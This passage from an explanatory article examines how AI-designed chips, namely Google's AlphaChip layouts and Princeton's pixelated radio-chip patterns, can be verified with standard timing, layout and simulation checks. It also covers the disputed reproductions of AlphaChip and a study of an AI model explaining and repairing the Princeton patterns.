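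Despite these results, a skilled team was able to run the released method and do slightly better than Google had. On the one test block Google has released, the San Diego team scored 0.761 with the pre-trained model, compared with 0.787 in Google's own published run (lower is better). Outsiders have not reproduced the claimed advantage over people and older programs. Patent law wouldn't require that advantage, because an invention can be patentable even if existing ones work better.

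The system is also unreliable in a way familiar from *Wands*. One run could settle on a good placement while another, with identical settings on the same machine, never improved. On a block with 532 macros, made by copying Google's test block four times, training from scratch failed on every attempt, but Google's pre-trained model succeeded. Google was therefore right that pre-training can matter, although it saved little time on the smaller blocks.

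The retest has two weaknesses. It used public designs, and Google's method may do better on the TPU blocks it was developed for. The main comparison also left out a newer version of the method, which uses a better program to position the gates, because Cheng and colleagues wanted to test the 2021 claims. Secrecy was a problem on both sides for a while. Goldie and colleagues say they asked more than ten times for files they needed to repeat the 2023 tests. The San Diego team has since put its code, scripts and data online.

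*Nature* added an editor's note to the paper in September 2023 and began a second peer review. A commentary published alongside the paper was retracted by its author. But an editor told Google's team in April 2024 that there was "little that actually needs correcting", according to Goldie and colleagues. That September the journal published an addendum and removed the note. Google released the pre-trained model at the same time and named the system AlphaChip (Google DeepMind, *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*). Google didn't provide benchmark results when *Communications of the ACM* asked for them.

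An engineering journal accepted the San Diego retest in December 2025, after two rounds of peer review. As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no successful reproduction by outsiders, and none appears to have followed in 2026. Anyone can now run the code, but the evidence that it beats human engineers still comes mainly from Google.

### Checking a finished layout

Google used the layouts anyway. Goldie and colleagues report that 57 of them went into three generations of TPU and a data-centre processor between 2020 and 2024. Google didn't have to settle the dispute first, because chip engineers check every finished layout with standard programs that work the same way whether a person or an AI placed the components.

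A timing program adds up the delays along every signal path and compares them with the time available between clock ticks. In one San Diego test of the processor design Ariane, signals had 1,300 picoseconds between ticks. With AlphaChip's placement, the slowest signal took 88 picoseconds too long, so the chip would have to run at about 720 megahertz instead of 769. The human expert's placement missed the limit by the same amount. A reviewer would send both back without needing to know how the AI chose its placement.

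A layout-rule checker flags shapes that the factory can't make reliably, such as two wires too close together. All the finished San Diego layouts passed except those for one design in a 7-nanometre research technology. Every layout of that design, including the human one, broke some spacing rules. The violations came from an error in how the team had modelled some of the macros, not from the placement method.

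Equivalence tools check that the layout still contains the intended circuit. One program uses the shapes in the layout to work out which components are connected, then compares those connections with the engineers' list. Another proves that the logic still does the same thing after the design software has rearranged it. This proof is similar to the machine-checked proofs for software.

None of these tools can show that the engineers intended the right circuit. The timing results also depend on the factory's data about its transistors, and engineers have to repeat the analysis at high and low temperatures and voltages. But AlphaChip only chooses where parts of the circuit go. If it places them badly, the chip will be slow, large or impossible to wire, and the tools will show this before anyone makes the chip.

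Engineers can check a placement without understanding it, but checking can take longer than designing. According to Mirhoseini and colleagues, engineers wait up to 72 hours for the tools to evaluate one placement, while the AI system generates one in under six hours. The system therefore learns from a quick score instead of the tools' full evaluation.

The quick score is a poor substitute for the full check. Cheng and colleagues compared 30 layouts with good scores and found a rank correlation of only 0.05 between the score and the worst signal delay. If a reviewer picked two of these layouts at random, the one with the better score would have the smaller worst delay only about 53% of the time and the shorter wire length about 70% of the time. Goldie and colleagues had objected to an earlier version of this comparison because it left out layouts with poor scores, which can make a correlation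 look weaker. But a developer will submit only layouts that scored well, so the reviewer needs the full results.

The review gives different verdicts on the method and on a layout it produced. Google's TPU layouts are confidential, so the last column shows what a reviewer with access to one could expect to find.

| | AlphaChip as a method | One finished layout |
|---|---|---|
| Described | Partly: two components readable only as compiled programs | Yes: the file fixes every shape |
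| Rebuildable | Partly: the code runs, but results vary and the claimed advantage is unconfirmed | Yes, by a factory with the same technology |
| Range stated | Too broad: "chips" in general, with few public tests | Yes: one block, one technology, stated speeds and temperatures |
| Evidence supplied | Mixed | Yes, from the standard tools |
| Mechanism explained | Partly: the training is known, the reasons for each placement are not | No, but the circuit is known |
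| Checkable by experts | Only on public designs | Yes |

### Radio chips with random-looking patterns

The Princeton chips handle signals that oscillate tens of billions of times a second. At such frequencies, the shape of a piece of metal largely determines how it affects a signal. Engineers usually combine a few standard shapes whose behaviour they know from textbooks. Kaushik Sengupta's group instead divides the area into a grid of small squares and uses a program to choose which ones to fill with metal, producing a pattern that looks like a QR code.

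*Generated Chip Designs Work in Mysterious Ways*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains how the group did this in a 2024 study. The researchers trained neural networks on simulated examples to predict how a pattern would affect a signal. A program then generated 4,000 random patterns, kept those whose predicted behaviour was closest to the target, changed them at random and repeated. The largest grid was 25 by 25 squares, which allows about 10^188 patterns, too many for any program to try them all. One design took about six minutes, compared with the 21 days the usual methods would have taken.

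The group had a handful of the designs manufactured, and the chips performed about as well as the networks had predicted. They also outperformed existing designs, according to Live Science's *AI-designed chips are so weird that 'humans cannot really understand them'*. In Electronics Online's *Researchers leverage AI for wireless chip design*, Sengupta similarly said that humans cannot really understand the designs, but added that "they can work better". He acknowledged that many of the generated designs did not work and that human designers still had to correct the program's mistakes.

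The failed designs make the method more expensive, but they don't make a working chip less safe if somebody simulates and measures each design before using it. The match between prediction and measurement is more important. Thompson's evolved circuit relied on the quirks of the chip it evolved on, whereas the Princeton program searched only in simulations, for patterns that should work under general physics. The manufactured ones did work. A reviewer would still want to measure several copies from different production batches, both hot and cold.

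She would have fewer standard tools than for Google's layouts. The factory's layout rules still apply, but there is no clock to check the timing against and no list of intended connections to compare with the metal. An engineer can simulate the pattern with a program that solves the equations of electromagnetism, without using the neural network that guided the search. This would catch a pattern that scored well only because the network's prediction was wrong.

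The engineer should also simulate the design at frequencies outside its target range. Suppose the group designs a metal pattern for an amplifier that works around 40 gigahertz. The search selects for good performance near 40 gigahertz and may not account for performance at 5. If the pattern sends the wrong signal back to the transistor at 5 gigahertz, the amplifier can start to oscillate on its own and drown out the signal it was meant to strengthen. A textbook pattern can cause the same problem, but an engineer would know where to look for it.

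### Explaining the patterns afterwards

In 2025 Sengupta began leading a $10 million project by government and industry to automate the design of wireless chips, according to Princeton University's *Princeton will lead U.S. effort to design better chips for wireless communication* (2025). Possible uses include satellites and self-driving cars. Other groups have also adopted the approach, and *TACS-RF* (2026) cites a May 2026 paper by Chenna and Hashemi on amplifiers with several layers of such patterns.

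The Princeton group has also tried to make its designs easier to follow. *Multi-Solution Inverse Design of Pixelated Patch Antennas Using an Autoregressive Transformer* (2026) cites a paper the group presented that year on amplifiers whose style can be controlled, from "Classical" to "Non-Intuitive". A reviewer could use this control to ask for a conventional version of a strange design. If the conventional version performs nearly as well, the developer has little reason to deploy the strange one.

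In *Can Language Models See the Circuit in Pixelated RFIC Passives?*, Zhou and Sengupta (2026) asked an AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, to explain the patterns. They gave it each layout as a grid of text characters, with no calculator or simulator. The model had to identify which pieces of metal were connected, describe an ordinary circuit that would behave the same way, and predict how the pattern would respond at different frequencies. They then checked the predictions with a simulation.

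The model correctly identified the connections in all 22 layouts, except for one isolated square that it missed. Its predicted responses had roughly the right shape but were about 16% too low in frequency, so it would place a 50 gigahertz feature at about 42. It came within 15% of the intended frequency for only three of the eight designs that a program had optimised for a purpose. Most of the error came from the circuits it described, not from its arithmetic, so parts of the explanations were wrong.

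Even so, the explanations helped with repairs. Zhou and Sengupta gave the model seven designs that had missed their targets, and let it change up to 12 squares and run five simulations for each. It improved all seven and brought five within their limits. In one design, it identified a large piece of metal connected only to the ground, and changed two squares to join it to the signal path instead. It predicted that the loss would fall from 0.799 decibels to 0.42. The simulation gave 0.456, which means the share of the signal's power lost fell from about 17% to 10%.

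Explanations should have to pass tests like this one, because the model predicted a number before the simulation was run. But Zhou and Sengupta ran each repair only once and didn't compare the model with a program making random changes. Luck probably doesn't explain all of the improvement. The model's first attempt improved all seven designs, before it had seen a simulation of any of its own changes. If random changes helped half the time, all seven would improve less than 1% of the time. However, nobody manufactured the repaired designs, so these results depend on the simulator's accuracy.

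| | A manufactured Princeton chip |
|---|---|
| Described | Yes: the pattern, plus the factory's technology |
| Rebuildable | Probably: manufactured copies matched predictions, but no outside team has reported a rebuild |
| Range stated | Partly: the intended frequencies, but a file should add temperatures and behaviour at other frequencies |
| Evidence supplied | Yes for the few designs measured, no for the rest |
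| Mechanism explained | Mostly no: AI-generated explanations are useful but inaccurate |
| Checkable by experts | Yes by simulation and measurement, not by inspecting the pattern |

### Which rows matter for safety

US patent law would usually require only the first three rows: description, rebuilding and range. A Princeton chip should meet this standard easily, because the whole pattern could fit on a page and a skilled engineer could have it manufactured without knowing why it works. But the patent might leave out whether the amplifier starts to oscillate in hot weather.

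Whether either kind of chip is safe to deploy depends on the rows for range, evidence and expert checking. A finished AlphaChip layout does well on all three, even though researchers still disagree about the method that produced it. The Princeton chip needs more work because its tests have to cover frequencies and temperatures the designers never set as targets.

As with the bracket, the missing explanation matters most if someone changes the design. If a carmaker puts the amplifier in a radar and then changes the antenna, the new antenna will affect the signals that reach the metal pattern. Without a reliable explanation, the carmaker has to repeat the tests, including those at frequencies the radar doesn't use.

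AlphaChip's disputed record would matter much more if Google asked a reviewer to approve the method itself, so that future layouts could skip the standard checks. She should refuse, because the same settings can lead to a good placement on one run and none on the next, and the score that guides the system poorly predicts whether signals will arrive on time.
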